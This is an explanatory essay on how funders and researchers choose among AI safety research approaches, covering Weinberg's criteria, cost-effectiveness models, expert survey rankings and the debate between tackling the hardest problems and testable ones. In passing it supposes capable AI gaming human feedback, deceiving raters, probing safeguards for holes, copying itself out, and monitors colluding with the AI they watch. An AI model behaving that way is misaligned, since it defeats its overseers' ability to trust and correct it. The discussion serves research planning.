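# How to Choose Between AI Safety Research Approaches: Fruitfulness, Side Benefits, Potential for Harm and Institutional Fit

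## What is being chosen, and the four criteria

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), universities, government institutes and small nonprofits all do it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts a year's papers and blog posts into several dozen research approaches, from training chatbots to developing mathematical theories of agency. Each approach has its own methods and its own account of how it would make AI less dangerous.

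Nobody can pursue all of them. A foundation with a fixed budget has to turn some proposals down, and a researcher with a few years to give can master one approach, perhaps two. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, made such a choice in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). The foundation offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. It starred its eight favourites and marked three others with a dagger to warn applicants of a high bar. Most of the starred areas were experiments on existing language models, such as the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The daggered areas included conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new schemes for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans pursues the goals its developers intend. Open Philanthropy acknowledged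 that the list leaned toward areas its own evaluators knew, and thought its priorities would probably change.

### The approaches

Four approaches give an idea of how unlike the options are.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, so that it produces more of what they rate highly. In later methods such as Constitutional AI, developers also write values and rules in ordinary language and train the model to follow them. Arb Research loosely estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models after their initial training, with most of the industry funding this work.

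Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's internals to work out how it computes its outputs. They break the network into interacting components, describe what each one computes, and then change the components to test those descriptions. Some now skip complete reverse-engineering and work on specific safety problems with simpler tools, such as probes that test for a single concept in a model's internal activity.

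A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or copying itself to another computer. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model or what safeguards to add, but the test itself does not make the model safer. Because evaluators can try only a tiny sample of what a model might do, a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence than one that does.

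Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Its researchers want results that would apply to advanced AI of any design, and they mostly don't experiment on current models. The field is small, with ten outputs for the year listed by Arb Research, compared with 34 for capability evaluations.

### The criteria

Behind every star and dagger in a list like Open Philanthropy's lie several judgements, and it helps to pull them apart.

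Fruitfulness is how likely an approach is to produce results that reduce risk, and how large those results would be. An approach can be strong on one and weak on the other. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas from a list of 105. The specialists judged whether solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and whether spending $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They rated mechanistic understanding of models as highly important but did not expect that funding to bring such progress. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities rated well on both questions, although only three people rated them.

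Side benefits are the good effects of an approach other than reducing the risk it targets, such as more reliable products, new science or trained researchers. RLHF shows why they should be judged separately from fruitfulness. A chatbot that does what its users ask is a better product today, whether or not the method will work on far more capable systems. Open Philanthropy had doubts about whether it would, because a sufficiently capable AI could game the scoring or deceive the people who do it. A funder who worries mainly about such systems could agree that RLHF has very large side benefits and still rate its fruitfulness low.

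Potential for harm covers the ways in which an approach could raise risk, whether it succeeds or fails. Even a project that is very likely to succeed can do damage. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network has to get the best possible performance out of it. Better techniques for doing this make the evaluator's warnings more reliable, but they are also more useful to anyone who wants to break in. One reader of the Arb Research review raised a related concern about AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of models that may be hostile. The reader thought it made catastrophe more likely by reducing the chance of early warnings. Failed projects can also do harm. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that some grantmakers regret grants they now consider harmful,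 including grants for advocacy that set off a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach.

Institutional fit is how well an organisation's skills, access, incentives and independence suit it to a given approach. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, named several projects that ought to exist but do not, including a high-credibility scorecard of AI companies. An AI company would be a poor fit for that project, even with excellent staff and a sound method, because it would be grading itself and its competitors. In interpretability, outside researchers are at a disadvantage, because studying the inside of the most capable models requires access that the frontier labs control. This is one reason O'Brien and colleagues recommended subsidised access for outside researchers.

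### Weinberg's criteria

Such lists go back to *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), an essay by Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The essay is about how a government should divide its money among fields as different as oceanography and high-energy physics. Weinberg proposed two kinds of criteria.

The internal criteria, which concern how well a field does its science, are whether the field is ripe for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. Only people who know the field from inside can judge this, but Weinberg worried that they would favour their own field, as when a panel of oceanographers recommends more oceanography. On such panels, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same", so he wanted people from neighbouring fields to sit on them.

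External criteria concern why anyone should pursue the field at all, and Weinberg thought them more important than internal criteria. He gave three external criteria. Technological merit depends on whether the research serves a technology worth having. He defined scientific merit by how much a field contributes to the disciplines around it. Social merit is relevance to human welfare and values. He called it the most controversial criterion because somebody has to say what those values are.

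Weinberg then graded five fields. He gave molecular biology the highest marks for ripeness and competence and an A+ for scientific merit. High-energy physics had first-rate people and plenty to do, but he called its direct bearing on welfare and technology "essentially nil" and complained that it used up brilliant people whom other fields needed. He thought behavioural scientists were good at their work and studied obviously important matters, but they seemed to him not to know how to attack their main problems. He judged manned space exploration to be remote from human affairs and from the rest of science. He thought nuclear energy, his own field, deserved strong support, and admitted that he was not impartial about it.

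The physicist Victor Weisskopf, then head of the European laboratory CERN, objected to Weinberg's grade for high-energy physics. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two Open Letters* (1964), he accepted all three external criteria and the definition of scientific merit, but disputed how Weinberg applied them. He argued that high-energy physics could not be remote from the rest of science because it studies the proton and neutron, the basis of all matter. Weinberg replied that few other fields needed its results to make progress. A shared list of criteria makes a disagreement easier to locate, but people can still disagree, as these two did, about whether a field rates well or badly.

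Most of Weinberg's scheme carries over to AI safety. Ripeness and competence belong to fruitfulness because they are reasons to expect results. Fruitfulness also includes technological merit, if the technology is a safe AI system, and the part of social merit that comes from avoiding a catastrophe. Scientific merit becomes a side benefit, because a good theory of how neural networks compute would be valuable science even if it never made a model safer. Institutional fit corresponds to what Weinberg called institutional choice, the question of whether universities, government laboratories or industry should do the work. He considered it equally important but put it aside. A survey of American physics took up part of this question in 1972. Its chairman, Bromley (2003), recalled in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* that the committee added a class of "structural"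 criteria, which covered the available scientists, instruments and institutions.

Potential for harm is the new criterion. None of Weinberg's criteria accounts for the damage a successful field might do. When he assessed nuclear energy, he emphasised power that would last millions of years and cheap fresh water from the sea, but didn't mention weapons or reactor accidents. He did worry about diverted talent, and about a public reaction against science if the manned space programme failed, but he made neither worry a criterion. Forty years later Bromley proposed six questions for setting priorities, and all six concern the good the research might do.

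Other fields do count harm. *WHO's criteria for ethical health research priority-setting* describes four principles in the World Health Organization's guidance on health research, one of which is to assess risks. The reason to assess them is especially clear in AI safety, because the purpose of the research is to lower a risk. The lowest score a field can get under Weinberg's scheme is zero, but an approach that speeds up the danger it was supposed to prevent should score below zero.

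### The money involved

Weinberg noticed that administrators avoid choosing while their budgets grow. He thought people had largely ignored the problem of choice because American government spending on research and development had risen so much, from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962.

AI safety is now in a period like that. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spread over 21 areas in its 2025 call.

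The total is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropic funding for AI safety came to under $5 billion in total up to mid-2026, and to around $9 million in 2017. It infers the $5 billion figure from the giving of Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, which has given away more than $6 billion, over half of it to other causes. The 80,000 Hours guide puts Coefficient's giving in 2025 at over $400 million, based on figures the foundation shared privately. The foundation's published figure is $351 million, which may be lower because it leaves out grants outside the three categories. (Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work at Coefficient.) None of these sums includes what the frontier labs spend on their own safety staff.

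More funding may become available. The guide cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI are publicly traded.

The choice between approaches matters even when there is money for nearly everything, because a mathematician who spends the next three years on evaluations can't spend them on agent foundations. Weinberg argued in 1963 that a field that is not short of money will be short of competent people, and funders now report such a shortage. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is its main constraint, and Muehlhauser expected a newly hired grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, possibly more than $100 million. Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, guessed that the field had about 50 full-time grantmakers and 1,400 people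 doing the work, though a Coefficient grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low. If those guesses are anywhere near right, a few dozen people's opinions about which approaches are promising decide where a very large amount of money goes.

People who accept all four criteria still disagree about how to choose. Some would estimate how much risk each approach removes per dollar and fund the best ones first. Others would start with the hardest part of the problem, keeping control of systems much more capable than people, because progress on the easier parts may be worthless without it. Many experimental researchers answer that they have no reliable way of finding mistakes in work that nobody can test on existing models. Some people favour safety methods that also improve products, since companies will adopt them without being forced. Critics object that a method that makes models more useful may also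 bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

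## Ranking approaches by expected risk reduction per dollar

Estimating risk reduction per dollar is the most direct way to choose, and it can appeal even to a funder with little faith in the estimates. Anyone who accepts one proposal and rejects another has already ranked the two, and unless the reasons are written down, nobody else can check whether they would also have ruled out the accepted proposal. When O'Brien and colleagues planned their survey of specialists, they worried that without a ranking, money might go to the most visible labs and already fashionable methods, crowding out lesser-known work that would achieve more.

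Intuition is also bad at judging how large differences are. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. Global health gets more than a thousand times as much, yet both sound like good causes that are short of money. Safety approaches may differ by less than that, but people call an approach "promising" whether it is slightly better than the alternatives or ten times better.

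Numbers also make it easier to disagree usefully. If one person calls an approach promising and another calls it unpromising, they can argue for a long time without finding out why they disagree. If both write down scores and discover that they agree about the cost, but one rates importance at 8 and the other at 2, they know to discuss importance.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Risk reduction per dollar is hard to estimate in one go, so people who favour scoring split it into parts. Holden Karnofsky developed the usual split around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, according to *ITN framework*, a reference page of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. 80,000 Hours later published a version in which every part is a ratio:

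good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, and the product is good done per extra dollar.

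A hypothetical approach receives $10 million a year, so an extra $1 million is a 10% increase. If a 10% increase would solve 0.5% of the problem, and every 1% solved would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, the extra $1 million would lower that chance by 0.005 percentage points. If the approach already received $100 million a year, the same $1 million would be only a 1% increase and, with the other two ratios unchanged, would lower the chance by a tenth as much.

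The score depends on how broadly the scorer defines the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does against "global health", because a narrow problem can be the best part of a broad one. Similarly, a well-chosen subfield of interpretability tends to score higher than interpretability as a whole.

### Why the next dollar buys less

The example assumed logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending produces the same amount of progress. If a doubling solves 5% of a problem, going from $10 million to $20 million costs $10 million, and the next 5% costs $20 million. Once spending has reached $1 billion, another 5% costs a further $1 billion. Progress is k × ln(z), where z is the money spent so far and k is a constant. The value of the next dollar is the slope, k/z, so it produces a tenth as much progress when past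 spending is ten times as high.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at this in 2014 from a model of problems of unknown difficulty, where a solution might take twice the work done so far or a hundred times as much. Suppose the probability of success is p if total spending rises from its current level z to y, and each doubling of spending in that range is equally likely to produce the solution. The chance that the next dollar produces it is then k/z, where k = p/ln(y/z). If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, a dollar spent now is worth kB/z. B is the problem's importance, 1/z is its neglectedness and k is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these three factors and took the match as some evidence for them.

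For quick estimates, he used a version with annual spending in place of z. He applied it to nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion a year in spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each dollar returns 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

Tractability matters less in this model than one might expect, because the guess about difficulty sits inside a logarithm. The logarithm is 2.3 if y is ten times present spending and 6.9 if y is a thousand times. Two people with these estimates disagree a hundredfold about how much work remains but only threefold about the value of a dollar. Cotton-Barratt made exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as perpetual motion, or that nobody can solve soon, such as sending people to other stars. Some of the sharpest disputes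 in AI safety are about these exceptions. A critic who thinks that RLHF cannot work on superhuman systems at any budget is claiming that k is so close to zero that no amount of neglect or importance could make up for it.

Logarithmic returns fit some research fields better than others. Cotton-Barratt cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries had arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns predict. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern. But Cotton-Barratt also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic behaviour only in mature ones. In young fields, their number grew with the square root of the total, so returns fell more slowly. The same may be true of AI safety, since most of its approaches are young.

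The difference matters when funding grows as quickly as it has lately. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI safety and related security work are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the rest of the field grew at the same pace and nothing else changed, the value of an extra dollar would fall to about 17% of its earlier level with logarithmic returns and 41% with square-root returns. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy once assumed that returns to GiveWell's grants diminish even more slowly, at a rate that would leave 51%. The more slowly returns diminish, the less a funder should favour an approach just because few others fund it. *Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

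Returns fall smoothly on any of these curves. Funders often talk of a funding gap, as though an organisation could use $2 million well and the next dollar not at all. Max Dalton and Cotton-Barratt argued against this view in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017). An organisation that has run out of good projects can hire for next year or keep a reserve, and donors rarely know exactly how much it can use well, so the expected value of a donation declines gradually.

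### Modelling AI safety

Cotton-Barratt then applied this kind of model to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes the project, for which the institute recommended a grant of $119,670. He planned to estimate the marginal cost-effectiveness of different kinds of safety work under uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive and how it will be designed. Direct work on safety problems is more cost-effective if it arrives soon, while theory and training new researchers look better if it is decades away. Another reason to favour near-term work is that future researchers can still take up long-term problems but can't go back and do the urgent work. People are also "near-sighted", in that they are better at solving problems close at hand and may misconceive distant ones entirely.

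*Optimizing AI Safety Research*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Cotton-Barratt, illustrates near-sightedness with a researcher who spends years making neural networks safe, only for advanced AI to use some other design. That hasn't happened so far, since today's leading language models are still neural networks, and someone who had used the cost-effectiveness model to avoid interpretability for fear of such a change would have chosen badly.

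Dalton built a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress, partly to compare technical research with strategy research. Strategy research asks how society should prepare for powerful AI, and includes topics such as arms races and international politics. Technical research fitted the model better because it has clearer feedback. A researcher who improves a training method can measure whether the resulting system behaves more safely. Strategy research affects outcomes through the decisions of governments and companies, and nobody can say what percentage of "the politics of AI" a good paper has solved. Another colleague, Seb Farquhar, had found that strategy, outreach and policy work was lagging behind the growth of the field. That suggests a high score for neglectedness, but the overall score can't be calculated without the other two ratios. Cotton-Barratt also counts setting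 priorities as strategy work, which makes his own project one of the hardest to score.

### The specialists' ratings

O'Brien and colleagues used expert opinion instead of a model. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written representative papers in the 105 areas, and 53 took part. Roughly half of the respondents were academics, and only one reported working mainly for a government. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

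The importance statement was that solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact, assuming someone put the solutions into practice. The tractability statement was about whether roughly $10 million of extra, targeted investment over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and called the product "promise", which can reach 25. Because the tractability statement specifies a sum of money, it also covers neglectedness, at least for respondents who considered what others were already spending.

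| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
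| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow. Six of the top ten areas are evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Theory ranked low. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, decision theory came 53rd and embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, came 59th.

O'Brien and colleagues also counted eight areas as highly important but not tractable at the $10 million scale, although their results list nine:

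| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language-model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 |
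| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (training stronger AI with the help of weaker AI) | 4.00 | 3.22 |

They described the eight areas as either security engineering or deep understanding of models. Iterated distillation and amplification is neither, so it is probably the extra one. They recommended larger programmes over two to five years for the security work. A strict ranking per dollar would put these areas low, but answers to a question about $10 million don't show whether an area is poor value at any budget or needs $100 million before anything works.

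### How far to trust the scores

Only three respondents rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to third place, and a "neutral" would have put it sixth. The results for agent monitoring, which had nine raters, and the detection of hidden capabilities, which came sixth with sixteen, are more reliable. Raters also agreed unusually closely on both.

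The cut-off for the list of most promising areas was also applied inconsistently. O'Brien and colleagues said they required an average of at least 4 on both questions, but two of their fifteen areas fall short on tractability. One is the mechanistic understanding of model reasoning, which therefore appears both among the most promising areas and among those that $10 million would not advance. The list omits two areas that did meet the requirement, including research on serving several value systems at once.

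Multiplying the averages is also doubtful, because the scale measures agreement, and the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Two areas can both score 5 for importance even if one would remove ten times as much risk as the other, because the statement being rated is only that the reduction would be significant. This hardly affects the order at the top, since adding the averages instead leaves the top five in place, apart from a tie for second. But it makes the distances between scores meaningless. The best area scores 4.6 times as high on promise as the worst, far less than the thousandfold differences that 80,000 Hours had in mind, and this ratio doesn't mean that it offers 4.6 times the value for money.

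Average scores can also hide disagreement. Specialists disagreed most about building AI with verifiable safety guarantees, and almost as much about feature and circuit analysis, the core of mechanistic interpretability. Both areas got middling scores because some specialists thought them excellent and others nearly useless.

Respondents rated fields they worked in, which raises the same problem as Weinberg's example of oceanographers judging oceanography, and because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check for favouritism. The ranking omits 29 areas that too few people rated, including everything under fairness, accountability and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. The two-year window also puts slow research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged, and this surely hurt agent foundations.

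The survey questions didn't cover potential for harm or institutional fit, but both came up in the responses. One respondent feared that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help people build them, which could cancel the safety benefit. The same respondent suggested funding independent researchers and academic labs to do the forecasting. The comment didn't affect the area's score of 21.25. Including harm and fit in the calculation raises other problems, and whether specialists can predict which research will succeed is a separate question.

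### Comparable work from 2026

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to keep their survey continuously up to date. The closest thing to a sequel is narrower and comes from other people. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, had 14 people from industry, government and civil society rate the importance of 68 possible projects in AI security. Seven more experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed. The score was:

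cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term makes neglectedness explicit, because a newcomer to a field with nine existing efforts gets a tenth of the credit. Gekker and colleagues also removed the even spacing between importance ratings by converting the scores from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. This fits the wording of their scoring guide better, but it lets a single 5 strongly affect the average. If three out of ten people give a 5 and the rest give a 4, the average is 37, and it falls to 28 if one of the three changes to a 4.

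Dividing by cost nearly reversed the ranking. Only two projects made the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft of AI systems came first for importance, at 46.89, but scored only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security guides came first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, with an importance of 8.75. A funder who followed the cost-effectiveness ranking would start with the hub, which may well be right for the first $100,000 but would not work as a plan for spending the first $100 million.

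The results do support O'Brien and colleagues on one point. Both groups rated confidential computing, which protects a model's data while the hardware is using it, as highly important but a poor use of modest funding. In the 2026 exercise, it scored 42.73 for importance, with unusually little disagreement, and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. Secure hardware for storing models and provable barriers against a model copying itself out show the same pattern. Because the two groups used different questions and formulas, their agreement is some evidence for the finding. However, Irregular, the security company that ran the project with the research organisation RAND, sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this and had RAND arrange independent reviews.

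Other large expert exercises from 2026 do not rank approaches by risk reduction per dollar. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study with 272 experts, ranks dangers by severity but does not assess how feasible or effective the remedies are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) collects points of broad agreement among researchers, so it is of limited use to a funder who wants to know where they disagree.

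### Critch's scorecard

One person can also do the scoring. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch graded ten research areas out of ten for how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He added a score for educational value, meaning what a researcher would learn from working in the area, and scores for neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the numbers entirely subjective. Five of the rows were:

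| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Critch lowered an approach's score for its potential for harm. He gave agent foundations only 3 for helpfulness partly because people could misuse a deep understanding of decisions, for example to manipulate public opinion. Preference learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF, got a 1. He expected companies to use it to sell products and to deploy powerful systems sooner, which would leave society less time to agree on rules. Interpretability and accountability scored well because they show that AI companies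 can technically meet the demands placed on them, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a law as unworkable.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, objected to Critch's score of 1 for robustness. Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so robustness research brings the release date forward without making the released system any more reliable. Christiano thought it more likely that companies weigh several qualities together, for instance by releasing a system once its combined reliability and speed are high enough. In that case, better robustness research makes the released system more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch confirmed that he meant something close to a fixed level. He thought reliability matters so much more than other factors in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only one is roughly correct.

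This exchange is a good example of why scoring is useful, because one odd score led within two comments to a factual question about how companies decide to release products. Christiano also suspected that most of Critch's unusual scores came from unusual estimates of how large the risks are, and no scoring method can settle which estimates are right.

The 2030 forecasts can already be partly checked. Neglect of preference learning has reached the predicted zero early, as hundreds of people at AI companies now adjust models after their initial training. Interpretability is becoming less neglected, as Critch expected, and at least half a dozen of the 21 areas on Open Philanthropy's 2025 list concern the internal workings of models. Accountability is harder to judge, but it was one of the categories in which no area received enough ratings from O'Brien's specialists to be ranked, which suggests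 that technical safety researchers, at least, still pay it little attention.

How neglected an approach looks depends on whose work you count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has raised £27 million for a worldwide alignment programme, which funded 60 projects in its first round. Alignment looks neglected by those figures, but Critch, who counted commercial work, saw preference learning as crowded. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people deliberately working on a problem, then lowers the tractability score if companies have already taken the best opportunities.

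Agent foundations is still a small field, as Critch predicted. Its small size raises its score under the formula, but 80,000 Hours considers neglect a good sign only when others avoid an area for bad reasons.

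## Hardest problem first, or what can be tested now

Some people think agent foundations stays small because it is hard and researchers can build a career faster on something easier, which they consider a bad reason. They think safety research is valuable only if it addresses the part of the problem we are most likely to fail to solve, usually the control of AI far more capable than people. Researchers who disagree choose problems where an experiment can show that their ideas are wrong, even if this means leaving the hardest questions for later.

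### The hard-parts argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its work on agent foundations, has argued that most plans for aligning AI miss the hard parts. The argument works only if the hard part can cause a catastrophe even when everything else goes well, and if somebody will solve the easier parts anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that avoiding catastrophe requires solving both an easy problem, with a 95% chance of success, and a hard one, with a 5% chance. The chance of solving both is 4.75%. Raising the easy problem's chance to 100% adds a quarter of a percentage point, while raising the hard problem's chance from 5% to 10% adds 4.75 points, nineteen times as much. But if a year's work could either solve the easy problem or raise the hard problem's chance by only a tenth of a point, the easy problem is the better use of the year.

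The first premise comes from a view about what happens after AI passes the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a MIRI statement that Soares co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also predicts that AI will pass through the human level quickly, as it did in Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. That would leave researchers little time to practise on systems about as capable as themselves.

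People who are happy with present models can hold this view too. Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably pick Claude. But he was still very worried about future models. If he is right, a method can work completely on today's systems without reducing the main danger.

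The automation of research has added support for the second premise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

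It's hard to argue that failures of this kind will go unsolved for lack of human researchers, even though eight hours is a short time and comparing people with the agents' best methods favors the agents. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with problems that have no such benchmark, such as supervising an AI on work that people cannot check, or getting a model to reveal what it knows. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) concludes that AI should take the tasks with a score anyone can verify, so that people are free to work on the others. One question left for people is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is close to what Soares and his allies mean by the hard part.

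John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complains that the field works on easy problems. Hiring could cause this without anyone intending it. Labs' safety work is heavy on engineering, so they hire very good engineers, and people who make immediate progress on ready-made problems do well. Nobody in this process has to spend long asking whether those problems matter for superintelligent AI.

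This side's best reply to the demand for feedback is that an experiment can produce a clear result about the wrong system. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a model whose lies people can check, then fail on the first model whose lies people can't check.

### The feedback argument

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argue the opposite. They also want research with outsized impact, and they think a small share of the work in a field produces most of its impact. But in their view, the factors behind good research multiply together, so a researcher with excellent judgement and no time achieves nothing, and more judgement doesn't help. Tractability is another of these factors, so it can't be close to zero either.

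They therefore look for problems on the border between order and chaos, because other people have already made the easy discoveries in orderly areas and nobody can find a way to start on the problems in chaotic ones. They consider much of the work on "futuristic" risks chaotic, because it is unclear which systems the risks would come from. Their example of a good project is designing a metric. People can hardly tell whether they are making progress without one, and once it exists they can compete to improve the score. They also advise doing only one or two unusual things per project, and keeping a list of ideas that don't work yet in case better models make them possible.

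Hendrycks and Woodside object to the hard-parts argument mainly because it reasons in the limit, which means judging a safety method by whether it would hold against an AI of unbounded capability. Almost no method passes this test, but the test decides the question in advance by letting only the attacker improve without limit. They reply that defences would improve too. If AI systems that attack and AI systems that monitor them both improve without limit, it matters which improves faster, and research can affect that.

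Hendrycks and Woodside also object to treating any remaining error as total failure. They consider going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe very valuable. If those figures were yearly odds of survival, the expected wait for a catastrophe would rise from 1,000 years to 10,000. But this assumes that failures happen at random, as they do with worn-out valves. A capable AI trying to get past its safeguards would search for the remaining hole, and a hole in one case in 10,000 may be as useful to it as a hole in one case in 1,000. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that this concern is valid, and concede that nobody should expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others and that monitoring systems might collude with the AI they are watching. Their answer is to avoid a world with one dominant AI, which is partly a political task.

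Their best argument against working directly on the hardest part is that people are bad at noticing their own mistakes. Their example is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The proof passed peer review, and nobody found the flaw for years. If this can happen in mathematics, where every step is open to inspection, a mistake in a theory about AI that nobody has built could go unnoticed for much longer.

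### Interpretability's original ambition

Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of the two accounts because it began as an attempt at the hard part, and many of its leading researchers now want to start with work that gives them feedback. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an early draft he now labels extremely out of date, Neel Nanda called the programme of interpretability pioneer Chris Olah one of the most ambitious in the area. Olah hoped to turn whole networks into algorithms that people could follow, and he and his collaborators had already extracted the algorithm that an image network used to detect curves.

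Nanda cared about interpretability for reasons close to Soares's concerns. Training searches for any network that performs well, and two networks can perform equally well while pursuing different goals. Their outputs alone would not reveal the difference, but someone who could read their internals might catch the bad one before a company released it. Nanda classed interpretability as "robustly good", meaning that many rough arguments favoured it and the case for it did not depend on any single story about AI being true.

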